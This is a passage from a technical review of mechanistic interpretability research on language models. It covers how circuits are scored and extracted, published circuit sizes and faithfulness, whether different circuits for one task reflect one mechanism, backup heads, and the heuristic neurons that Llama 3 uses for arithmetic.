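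The researcher then scores every edge. The direct method, which ACDC uses, is to patch one edge at a time with its value from the contrast prompt and record how much the task score changes. According to *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), this takes two runs of the model per edge, or about 65,000 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small.

Attribution methods estimate all these effects together. If an edge carries e on the original prompt and e′ on the contrast prompt, its score is approximately

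(e − e′) × the gradient of the task score with respect to e,

where the gradient is the rate at which the task score changes as the edge's value changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the gradient at a single point. This can mislead when a component has saturated, because its gradient is then near zero even if the component matters a great deal. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points, usually five, between the contrast prompt and the original. Most of the studies discussed here use it.

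With the scores in hand, the researcher keeps the edges with the largest ones. Some methods start at the output instead and repeatedly add the strongest edge that leads into the circuit so far, which keeps the circuit connected. The last step is to run the model with the circuit's edges at their original values and all other edges at their contrast values. Researchers now usually express faithfulness as a fraction:

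(circuit's score − contrast score) ÷ (full model's score − contrast score)

A value of 1 means the circuit scores as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the contrast run. By convention, researchers accept a circuit at 0.85 or above, though some accept 0.80.

The score a circuit needs to reach a given percentage depends on the contrast. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits. If ablating everything leaves no preference, a circuit needs a score of 3.4 to reach 85 per cent. If ablating everything makes the model prefer the wrong name by 4 logits, as swapping the names should roughly do, the scale runs from −4 to 4 and the circuit needs only 2.8.

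### Published sizes

The circuit sizes in the table come from Arora and colleagues for subject-verb agreement, Veloso and Schütze for gender, Punzo and colleagues for animacy, and Pomerants and colleagues for protein repeats. ESM-C and ESM-3 are protein models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, respectively.

| Task and model | Value given to omitted parts | Faithfulness | Circuit size |
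|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | Average | Nearly 100% | About 200 neurons |
| Agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | Average | Just over 80% | About 100,000 edges between neurons |
| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B | Contrast prompt | 80% | 10,000 edges (0.6%) or more |
| Animacy, Qwen 3 4B | Contrast prompt | 85% | 1.74% of edges |
| Animacy, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B | Contrast prompt | 85% | 7–13% of edges |
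| Protein repeats, ESM-C | Contrast sequence | 85% | About 25% of heads and MLP layers, or 3.3% of edges |
| Protein repeats, ESM-3 | Contrast sequence | 85% | 14–17% of heads and MLP layers, or 5.2% of edges |

In the agreement task, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents" or after a longer phrase like "The secretaries near the cars". Earlier work had compared learned features with the output of an MLP layer, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. A single coordinate of that vector has no special meaning, since every neuron in the layer contributes to it. Arora and colleagues instead counted activations, which are the neurons' values before the layer's output weights mix them. Each activation belongs to one neuron because the nonlinear function acts on neurons separately. This change alone made the circuits about 100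 times smaller.

Learned features still gave slightly smaller circuits until Arora and colleagues also changed the scoring method. Their method, RelP, treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the given input. It needs one backward pass, whereas their version of integrated gradients needed ten. They used this simplified model only to rank neurons and tested the circuits on the original. Keeping only a circuit of about 200 neurons preserved the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and ablating that circuit removed the choice almost completely. Results were similar on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

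Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the study counts each one separately at every token position, so 200 is a tiny share. But the count includes only MLP neurons. The attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb run as usual and don't add to the total.

The connections between the neurons are far less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have up to half a million edges between them, and needed about 100,000 of those edges, or about 100 per neuron, to pass 80 per cent faithfulness. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as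 neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

Percentages can also make a large circuit look small. Veloso and Schütze call their gender circuits quite small because 10,000 edges are under 1 per cent of the graph and 100,000 are under 7 per cent. But 1 per cent of that graph is about 16,000 edges, half as many as GPT-2 small has in total. Veloso and Schütze added edges 10,000 at a time, so they couldn't have found a circuit with fewer than 10,000.

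Which of the protein models ESM-3 and ESM-C is sparser depends on the unit counted. ESM-C needs a larger share of its heads and MLP layers but a smaller share of its edges. In ESM-3, the circuit for inexact repeats includes nearly every MLP layer, but Pomerants and colleagues recovered most of its performance with about 3 per cent of the neurons in each layer. In ESM-C they needed about 7 per cent.

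The choice of corrupted input also affects circuit size. Pomerants and colleagues corrupted the second copy of a protein segment by replacing its amino acids with similar ones, replacing them with dissimilar ones, shuffling them or masking them. Replacement with similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits, and the larger circuits mostly contained these smaller ones. This may be because a milder change leaves more of the model's ordinary processing intact, so fewer edges are needed to restore it.

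In the animacy study, Punzo and colleagues removed the 20 highest-scoring edges from each of four models, and faithfulness fell below 10 per cent in all of them. Removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. To preserve the behaviour, however, they had to keep up to 13 per cent of the edges. One of the most important edges carries the token vectors into the first MLP layer, which contributes little directly to the final choice between a person and a thing. Punzo and colleagues think this layer prepares information for later ones. Cutting an edge that most later steps depend on ruins the output even if little of the computation happens there, so a short list of crucial edges is weak evidence that a computation is sparse.

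### The cost of the last few per cent

Elimadi measured how circuit size grows with the required faithfulness. He trained GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens of web text, then ran EAP-IG on 200 prompts for each of two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The table gives faithfulness at each circuit size.

| Edges kept | Share of all edges | IOI | Greater-Than |
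|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 13% | 88% |
| 256 | 0.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 512 | 1.6% | 73% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 87% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 89% | 94% |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 90% | 87% |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 91% | 97% |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 98% | 97% |

The IOI circuit passes the 85 per cent threshold with 1,000 edges, reaches 90 with 4,000 and passes 95 with 16,000. These are the first sizes tested that reach each threshold, so the exact crossing lies between the listed size and the one before it. Greater-Than passes 85 per cent with only 128 edges but needs thousands to pass 95. Both circuits are therefore sparse if 85 per cent is enough, but passing 95 takes between a quarter and half of the model's edges.

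Wu and Barez also kept 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small for IOI but recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance, compared with 87 per cent in Elimadi's study. Elimadi's model had extra training, and the two studies may also differ in prompts and in how they computed the score.

The last few per cent of the score might take many edges to recover because the model really does spread part of the computation thinly. After the first 1,000 IOI edges, 13 per cent of the score is missing and 31,491 edges remain, so each remaining edge would supply about 0.0004 percentage points on average. If the shares were about equal, no ranking could recover the missing 13 per cent with only a few edges.

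But the table suggests that the ranking is also at fault. If the scores put edges in the right order and their effects added up, each batch of edges would add less per edge than the one before. In the IOI results, the 7,000 edges after the first 1,000 add 4 points, and the next 8,000 add 7. In Greater-Than, going from 2,000 edges to 4,000 lowers faithfulness from 94 per cent to 87. Some useful edges must rank far down the list or work only in combination with others, and some edges near the top must reduce faithfulness. Elimadi ranks edges by the size of their effect regardless of direction, so the circuit also includes edges that push against the right answer.

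Wu and Barez give two general reasons edge scores mislead. Gradients are noisy, so an irrelevant edge can get a sizeable score on a particular input, and scoring each edge separately ignores the joint effects of several edges. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise but still misses the joint effects.

The long tail does not appear to be mostly sampling noise, which would change from one set of prompts to the next. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with three different sets of prompts and found circuits that overlapped by 80 to 100 per cent (shared edges as a fraction of all the edges in either circuit). Random sets of edges of the same size restored almost none of the behaviour. The edges in those large circuits are therefore not arbitrary, although a scoring method with a consistent bias would select the same wrong edges every time.

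Pomerants and colleagues ran their search five times, and in ESM-3 it found heads more consistently than neurons. Of the 180 heads that appeared in at least one circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. They suggest that the neurons varied partly because the search kept a fixed percentage of them in every layer, and partly because some neurons matter only for particular examples. These example-specific neurons would be real parts of the computation that few inputs use, and a circuit meant to cover many inputs would have to include them all.

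Elimadi also compared his model with versions trained to keep their predictions steady under small worst-case changes to the token vectors. These versions still did IOI with over 99 per cent accuracy. The four that passed his robustness check needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90 per cent faithfulness and 2,000 to reach 95 per cent, while the ordinary model needed 4,000 and 16,000. A pair of models trained on different text showed a similar gap. At 85 per cent faithfulness, the circuits were the same size.

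So a network can do IOI well without a tail of thousands of edges. This doesn't settle what the tail does in the ordinary model, but the result is easier to explain if many of the weak edges are side effects of ordinary training. With swapped names, every omitted edge carries information from a prompt with the names the other way round. An edge that slightly raises whichever name it carries will then lower the score, even if it plays no particular part in working out who received the drink, so its influence may not belong to the mechanism. The main robust model reaches 97 per cent with 2,000 edges but only 92 per cent with 4,000, so its 2,000-edge circuit may have done well partly by luck, which weakens the comparison.

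All these sizes are best read as upper limits. An extraction method returns the smallest circuit it finds, as Elimadi notes, and a better search might find a smaller one.

### Templates and ordinary questions

On the other hand, the narrow tasks make circuits smaller than they would be for ordinary text. The agreement test uses four sentence templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each. Veloso and Schütze fill slots in phrases such as "[SUBJECT] is nice, isn't", and all the animacy prompts share one passive sentence frame. When a prompt and its contrast share a frame, as with the reference sentences that Wang and colleagues used, the circuit can leave out the grammar and account only for the word that differs.

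Researchers also discard inputs on which a model fails. Punzo and colleagues kept the 45 to 50 per cent of pairs on which each model chose correctly for both sentences, and searched for circuits on pairs where it did so by a clear margin. Pomerants and colleagues kept only protein sequences on which their models did well. This is sensible when the aim is to explain how a model succeeds, but it selects the inputs on which the mechanism is likely to be cleanest.

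The animacy circuits usually kept working outside their template when only the sentences or only the expected answers changed. When both changed, with different passive sentences and names as answers, the circuits chose correctly 5 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 84 to 94 per cent for the full models. Each full model must therefore use parts outside its circuit to handle animacy in those sentences. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for this behaviour but not "the" circuit for animacy.

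Wu and Barez looked for circuits in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for individual questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model has 386,713 edges. On astronomy questions, circuits found with the EAP-IG method needed about 100,000 edges, or 26 per cent of the total, before they did better than randomly chosen edges.

The usual faithfulness fraction also became unreliable on these questions. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the contrast run −0.16 and a circuit of 5,000 edges 0.10, which gives the circuit a faithfulness of over 200 per cent. Wu and Barez therefore use a measure that treats scoring above the full model as an error, just like scoring below it, and this circuit gets 0 on that measure.

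Ordinary questions may have needed 100,000 edges because they require dense computation or because the search fails on them. To find out which, Wu and Barez built on an observation from IOI that EAP-IG sometimes missed a small faithful circuit for a prompt but found one when run on a paraphrase. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, tries many candidate circuits and keeps the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original question. Circuits with about 5,000 edges, 1.3 per cent of the total, recovered on average roughly 60 per cent of the model's performance on an MMLU question. Wu and Barez conclude that the large edge counts came from the search failing to find smaller circuits.

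That is good evidence that EAP-IG overstates how many edges a single question needs, but weaker evidence that the computation is sparse. Sixty per cent is well short of the usual threshold, and in Elimadi's IOI results most of the edges were needed to get above 85 per cent. Each of these circuits also has to match only one number on one question, so several quite different circuits might pass. Choosing the best of many candidates makes a lucky match more likely.

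## Many different small circuits for the same task

Wu and Barez's search produced many circuits for each question, so they could choose the best. If several quite different circuits pass the usual tests, a researcher who finds one has not necessarily found the mechanism. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits and found them on all nine benchmarks they tried. They conclude that circuits are not unique and that behaviour arises from "a dense and compositional regime" of competing, partly redundant mechanisms. Their experiments support the first conclusion much better than the second.

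### Two circuits that share 96 edges

Chen and colleagues used DiscoGP, which finds a circuit by training. Each edge of the model gets an adjustable number that sets its chance of staying in the circuit. Training changes only these numbers, not the model's weights, and favors circuits that answer correctly, have few edges, and cause the rest of the model to fail when they are removed. Omitted edges carry zeros instead of contrast values, which still hold much of the original information, so the circuit has to work on its own. Researchers call such a circuit a sheaf.

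To find a second circuit, Chen and colleagues run the search again with a fourth goal, a penalty on edges that an earlier circuit uses. For IOI this gave circuit A, with 1,158 edges (3.56 per cent of the model's edges), and circuit B, with 1,289 (3.97 per cent). Each gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated name on every prompt. If either circuit is removed, the rest of the model does so on about 46 per cent of prompts, slightly worse than guessing. A and B share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. On the other eight benchmarks, which test grammatical agreement and the completion of Python documentation, the paired circuits overlap by 5 to 11 per cent and score between 91 and 100 per cent.

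Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, but A and B share 96 edges, and two random circuits of the same size would share about 46. Without the penalty for reusing edges, two runs that differed only in their random starting values shared 292 edges, where chance would give 27. In another series of runs with the penalty, the first two circuits still shared 213.

The circuits also differ less in their nodes than in their edges. A uses 68 per cent of the graph's nodes and B uses 73 per cent, and the two sets overlap by 64 per cent. So each circuit includes most of the nodes, even though it is sparse in edges.

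### The edges that every run keeps

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search twenty times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all twenty. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

The ratio of 11 edges shared by all the circuits to 7,382 used by any is less informative than it looks, because adding runs can only shrink the first number and increase the second. A better comparison is with random circuits of the same size. Twenty of them would together use about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many, and just three would be expected to share less than one edge. The real circuits shared 105 edges after three runs and 11 after twenty, even though the penalty discouraged reuse.

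Those 11 edges alone exceed 90 per cent accuracy on IOI. An exhaustive search among them found a circuit of three edges that scores 86.7 per cent. The three edges form a chain from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 of layer 10, then to the end of the model. Chen and colleagues then cut these edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges cut from the full model | IOI accuracy |
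|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The second row doesn't establish their conclusion that no edge is indispensable, because accuracy measures only which name is ahead, not by how much. GPT-2 small normally prefers the right name by about 3.6 logits. If each cut reduced that margin by 2 logits, one cut would leave the right name ahead by 1.6 and two would put it behind by 0.4. The table is therefore compatible with each edge carrying more than half of the model's preference.

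When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. Their search found no circuit above 80 per cent accuracy when it was barred from using these edges.

Finding circuits without the core required splitting the task by the order of the names. In one half, prompts follow the pattern "Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", and the answer is always the second name mentioned. In the other half, it is always the first. On each half, the search found working circuits without any of the three edges, using less than 3.5 per cent of the model. However, a circuit can pass one half by always giving the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these circuits may solve an easier problem than IOI.

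The core also weakens the completeness test. All twenty circuits contain the three edges, so deleting any of the circuits deletes those edges, which is enough to ruin the full model's performance. A circuit would therefore pass with almost any choice of the other 900 or so edges. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the edges common to all runs may be essentially indispensable and that the extra edges may partly be noise. That reading fits their numbers better than the claim that there is no core.

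### Why many circuits should exist

Chen and colleagues explain their findings with the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that for any task, a model contains several circuits that share few edges and each reproduce the behaviour. Their argument for it has four steps.

1. Contributions add. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to each output score on each prompt. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
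2. Subsets are numerous. The number of ways to choose s edges out of E grows extremely fast, while the possible sums all lie within a limited range. Divide that range into small cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, and their sums differ by at most δ.
3. Some of these pairs have little in common. If one cell holds more circuits than could all overlap heavily with a given circuit, it must contain two that overlap only slightly.
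4. A decision margin hides the remaining difference. If the model's top answer leads by γ, and no score changes by as much as γ/2, the top answer stays the same.

For example, there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 edges out of 30. If each edge contributes between −1 and 1 to a circuit's score, the score lies between −10 and 10. Dividing that range into cells 0.01 wide gives 2,001 cells for one prompt, with an average of 15,000 circuits per cell. Two prompts give about 4 million cells, with an average of 7.5 circuits per cell. Three prompts give 8 billion cells, and the counting argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits agree.

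The guarantee also has a limit in real models. GPT-2 small has roughly 10^1,937 circuits of 1,000 edges. If each score can fall into about 100 cells, that is enough to guarantee a match on about 970 scores. This covers about 970 prompts if the researcher looks only at the difference between two names' scores, but not even one prompt if the researcher compares the model's entire output, which has 50,257 scores. Matches can still happen beyond this limit, because sums tend to bunch in the middle of the range, but the theorem no longer guarantees them.

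The counting argument shows that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but Chen and colleagues only assume that either one agrees with the full model. They also assume that contributions add, which is doubtful when a search zeroes 96 per cent of a network with attention and nonlinear neurons. Even if the theorem held for GPT-2, it would not establish whether the model's computation is dense in the usual sense. The theorem concerns how many small circuits there are, and a model could have many of them without needing many parts for any one answer.

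### Ablations that cancel out

If a huge number of subsets reproduce the output, as the counting argument suggests, finding one of them is weak evidence that the model works that way. A search over ablations can succeed by removing parts whose effects cancel.

Suppose a model has three parts that affect the difference between its scores for the right name and the wrong one. Part R identifies which name occurs twice and adds 3 to the difference. Part P adds 2 on every prompt in the dataset, and part Q subtracts 2 in response to P. In the intact model, P and Q cancel, so the answer depends on R.

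| Parts left running | Lead of the right name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 | Right |
| R | 3 | Right |
| P | 2 | Right |
| P and Q | 0 | A guess |

A search that rewards right answers and few parts scores P and R equally. If it keeps P, the result is a one-part circuit with perfect accuracy, although P makes no net difference to what the model does. The circuit works only because the search also deleted Q. A strict completeness test would catch this case, since deleting P from the model leaves Q with nothing to respond to, so the lead stays at 3 and the answer stays right. But a search over thousands of edges can produce a circuit that includes both P and one connection that R depends on, and that circuit passes the completeness test too.

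With thousands of edges, the search can succeed by removing a set of positive and negative contributions that add up to about zero, or that change the lead without reversing it, even if they don't form neat pairs like P and Q. Testing on new prompts only partly protects against this, because prompts from the same templates share the regularities that the search used. Drori tests for this weakness directly by applying pruning to a nonsense task, and adversarial ablation guards against it by looking for the ablations that do the most damage instead of the least.

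The three-edge IOI circuit may be an example. Nothing in the chain feeds the inputs that decide where head 7 of layer 10 attends, so the head must average over all the tokens so far. Wang and colleagues listed this head among those that lower the scores of the names they attend to. Averaging over a prompt, it would lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once, which leaves the right name ahead. That would explain how three edges can reach 86.7 per cent without locating a name. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to the right name and lowers its score. This explanation is based on the wiring and the head's known role, and nobody has tested it on the three-edge circuit. If it is correct, the circuit solves IOI by a method that GPT-2 small doesn't use.

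### Stricter tests, fewer circuits

If loose tests let in circuits that the model doesn't use, stricter tests should make different runs agree more. Chen and colleagues repeated their search with other methods, and two of their comparisons test this. ACDC examines edges in a fixed sequence of layers, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so they shuffled it, filling the omitted edges either with zeros or with values from a contrast prompt. They also ran Edge Pruning, which like DiscoGP trains a number for each edge, and rewarded either only the right answer to the task or a match to the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

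| Method and test on IOI | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Share common to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, omitted edges carry zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, omitted edges carry contrast values | 353 | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, right answer only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning, full output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 29% |

The number of runs may differ between the two methods, so only comparisons within a method are safe. Within each method, changing the test raised the common share about sixfold. For Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two runs rose from 6.4 to 34 per cent, and on the Python documentation task it rose from 10.9 to 34.4 per cent. The circuits stayed small throughout.

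Chen and colleagues regard the agreement under the stricter goal as somewhat illusory, because they think matching every output makes the search keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. That may be true of some edges, but their own theorem predicts the same agreement for a different reason, since each additional number a circuit has to match rules out more of the accidental solutions.

Zero ablation probably loosens the test in another way. A stream of zeros never occurs in the model's ordinary use, so a circuit found under zero ablation may rely on behaviour that occurs only in that condition. Even under the stricter tests, though, about 70 per cent of the edges that appear in some run are missing from at least one other, and this variation still needs an explanation.

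### Backup heads and self-repair

Part of the explanation may be that models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that usually perform IOI, backup heads took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same pattern more generally. When they ablated an important head or layer, other components compensated, which they called the hydra effect.

Self-repair makes ablation misleading in two ways. Ablating one part can seem to have little effect because a backup compensates, which leads researchers to undervalue the part. A search that ablates the main heads may also activate the backups, and then return a circuit of backups as a faithful account of the model.

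Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits differ from backup heads because backup heads become active only after an ablation, while the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. They have little evidence that the circuits are active in normal runs, because they tested each one only with the rest of the model switched off. Their completeness results suggest the opposite. Deleting circuit A leaves 93 per cent of circuit B's edges in place, so if B were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept answering correctly, as it does when backup heads take over. Instead its accuracy fell to 46 per cent. Either the 96 edges that A and B share are essential to the task, or the remaining parts of the model interfere with B. Neither explanation fits two complete mechanisms running side by side.

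### One mechanism behind many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of whether different circuits implement different mechanisms. Jingcheng Niu also worked on *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, but the later paper's conclusion is more modest.

Makou and colleagues used a copying task that doesn't depend on what the words mean. The model reads five random words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the same five words again, and must produce the target. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a control condition mixed the bands. They ran the circuit search algorithm ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The task is the same in every condition, so any difference between one model's circuits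 comes from the words or from the search.

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their edges on average, and two for different bands shared 36.6 per cent. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four biggest models, so the circuits looked specialised. But the low overlap within a band shows how unstable the search is. Only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges recurred in all three runs on the same band, even though each circuit worked just as well on the test prompts from the other runs.

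Makou and colleagues then tested the edges found in only one band's circuit. These edges achieved nothing by themselves. When added to the edges common to all five conditions, they raised accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

Keeping only the edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. This shared core contains a known copying mechanism, in which some heads mark each word with the word before it, and others use those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of this second type were in the core.

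A core limited to the edges found in all five conditions would have hidden this, because in the largest model those edges recovered only 14 per cent of circuit accuracy. Counting only the edges common to every run, like the 11 edges out of 7,382 in GPT-2 small, can therefore badly understate how much the runs agree.

Makou and colleagues also showed that their method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where the separation is clean. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue words. After one cue the model must copy from the prompt, and after the other it must ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In six of the models, direct ablations confirmed that the first rule depended on attention heads and the second on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, while circuits for different rules overlapped by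 21 per cent, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

They attribute the variety of circuits to the way ACDC prunes. When several routes can carry the same signal, the search must keep some and drop others, and small differences in the prompts determine which ones it keeps. An independent ranking of the edges supports this explanation. Most edges found in only one band's circuit ranked near or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size.

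The study has limits. Copying and subject-verb agreement, which gave similar results in a smaller replication, are both simple tasks, and the circuits do not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component. Many studies also keep everything that a selected head or layer sends out, including connections the search rejected, so a circuit can look faithful because of connections outside it. With those extra connections kept, the strict core in the largest model scored 85 percentage points higher than it did with only its own edges.

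### Density, redundancy or a weak test

Even an exhaustive search can find many circuits for the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every possible circuit. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network, and the numbers grew steeply with network size. They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique to be useful.

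Sometimes a task has several correct circuits because a researcher has grouped different problems together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard methods never check whether a model processes all the examples in a dataset the same way, and can return only one circuit even if it doesn't. Indirect object identification (IOI) may be such a case, since Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that circuits for single IOI prompts fall into families based on the sentence template.

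These explanations leave open whether the many circuits in GPT-2 small are evidence of dense computation. A dense computation would have many circuits for the same task. In the network that Newgas trained, any random tenth of the neurons would do the job with more noise, so almost every sample of that size would count as a circuit. But if the language models here computed in that way, random subsets should work in them too, and they do not. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and the circuit performed better every time. Independent searches also select the same edges far more often than chance would allow.

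Redundancy between whole circuits also looks unlikely. If a model had several complete mechanisms for a task, it should still be able to do the task after losing one. In GPT-2 small, deleting a single circuit reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In the Pythia models, it reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to below half a per cent for the rest. There is much better evidence for redundancy among individual edges and heads, such as the backup heads.

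That leaves weak tests as the main reason circuits for the same task can look so different. A circuit only has to match a few numbers on narrow prompts, and a search can do this with a small core plus a large and variable set of other edges. Some of these edges may substitute for one another, some may only offset the side effects of ablation, and some may make small contributions of their own. Only the last group would support dense computation, and comparing lists of edges can't show how large that group is. One way to find out would be to take the intact GPT-2 small, replace the values on the 7,371 edges outside the common core with values from a contrast prompt, and measure how far the logit difference falls. Using these values instead of zeros would avoid the disturbance that zeros cause. A large fall would mean that many of these edges each contribute a little.

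## Whether arithmetic and factual recall run on algorithms or heuristics

The proposal that language models answer by adding up many rules of thumb comes largely from research on arithmetic. Sums make a good test case because the right answer is known and researchers can try every pair of small numbers. Networks trained only on sums can learn tidy procedures. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on n-digit addition handles each digit position in a separate stream. Language models learn addition from ordinary text, and since 2024 researchers have given four different accounts of how they add.

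### From 226 − 68 to 158

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama 3 8B answers the prompt "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to 999, so it must produce the answer, 158, in one step. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. They ran the same tests on Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B.

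Only a few attention heads mattered. Three of them each copy information about one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the "=" position. Three more heads were enough for subtraction, while multiplication took 20 in total. Before this copying, the first MLP layer adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. MLP layers in the second half of the model then combine the two numbers. From layer 16 on, a simple classifier can extract the answer from the residual stream at the "=" position.

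Nikankin and colleagues next patched the neurons in these later layers one at a time and ranked them by effect. When they kept the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, and set the rest to their average values, the model still produced the right answers. That is 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation, and any two operations share only about half of them. The count excludes the earlier MLP layers, which ran in full, and the test used only arithmetic problems that the model gets right.

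To find out what a neuron does, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers and checked which number tokens its output weights promote. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of 158. The researchers sorted rules like this one into five types.

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result lies between 150 and 180 |
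| Remainder | The result is a multiple of 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result has 6 as its middle digit |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same, which in subtraction favours 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers. Their outputs often encode information for later layers instead of raising particular answers.

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that k prompts satisfied, it took the k prompts on which a neuron had its strongest effect and accepted the match if at least 60 per cent of them satisfied the rule. It matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. The researchers could not name a pattern for the other 290 or so.

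The 60 per cent threshold is strict for narrow rules and lenient for broad ones. About one subtraction in eight gives a multiple of 8, so an unrelated neuron would score about 12 per cent on that rule. It would score 50 per cent on the rule that the first number is even, because half of all prompts meet it. The researchers also wrote the list of rules themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model.

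### How overlapping rules single out one answer

Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 with five rules, each of which adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it. The model can apply each rule without knowing the full sum. The sum is odd because 36 is even and 59 is odd. It is a multiple of 5 because the last digits are 6 and 9. It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 because 36 leaves 0 and 59 leaves 2. The last two rules use the rough sizes of the numbers, and one places the sum between 70 and 100 while the other places it between 90 and 120.

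| Candidate | 70–100 | 90–120 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Leaves 2 after division by 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 92 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 65 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

95 scores 5, and no other number scores more than 3. Removing any one rule leaves 95 ahead by 1, but removing any two leaves it tied with at least one other number. Without the rules for odd numbers and multiples of 5, for example, 92, 95 and 98 all score 3.

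Nikankin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. When they silenced all the neurons of one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Accuracy fell much further when they silenced neurons from all the rules that fit a particular prompt. In Pythia 6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they checked.

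They also compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong sums had more matching neurons, contrary to what they expected, but those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. Some neurons also don't activate on prompts that fit their rule, so the model seems to fail because its rules are unreliable rather than missing.

### Numbers on a helix

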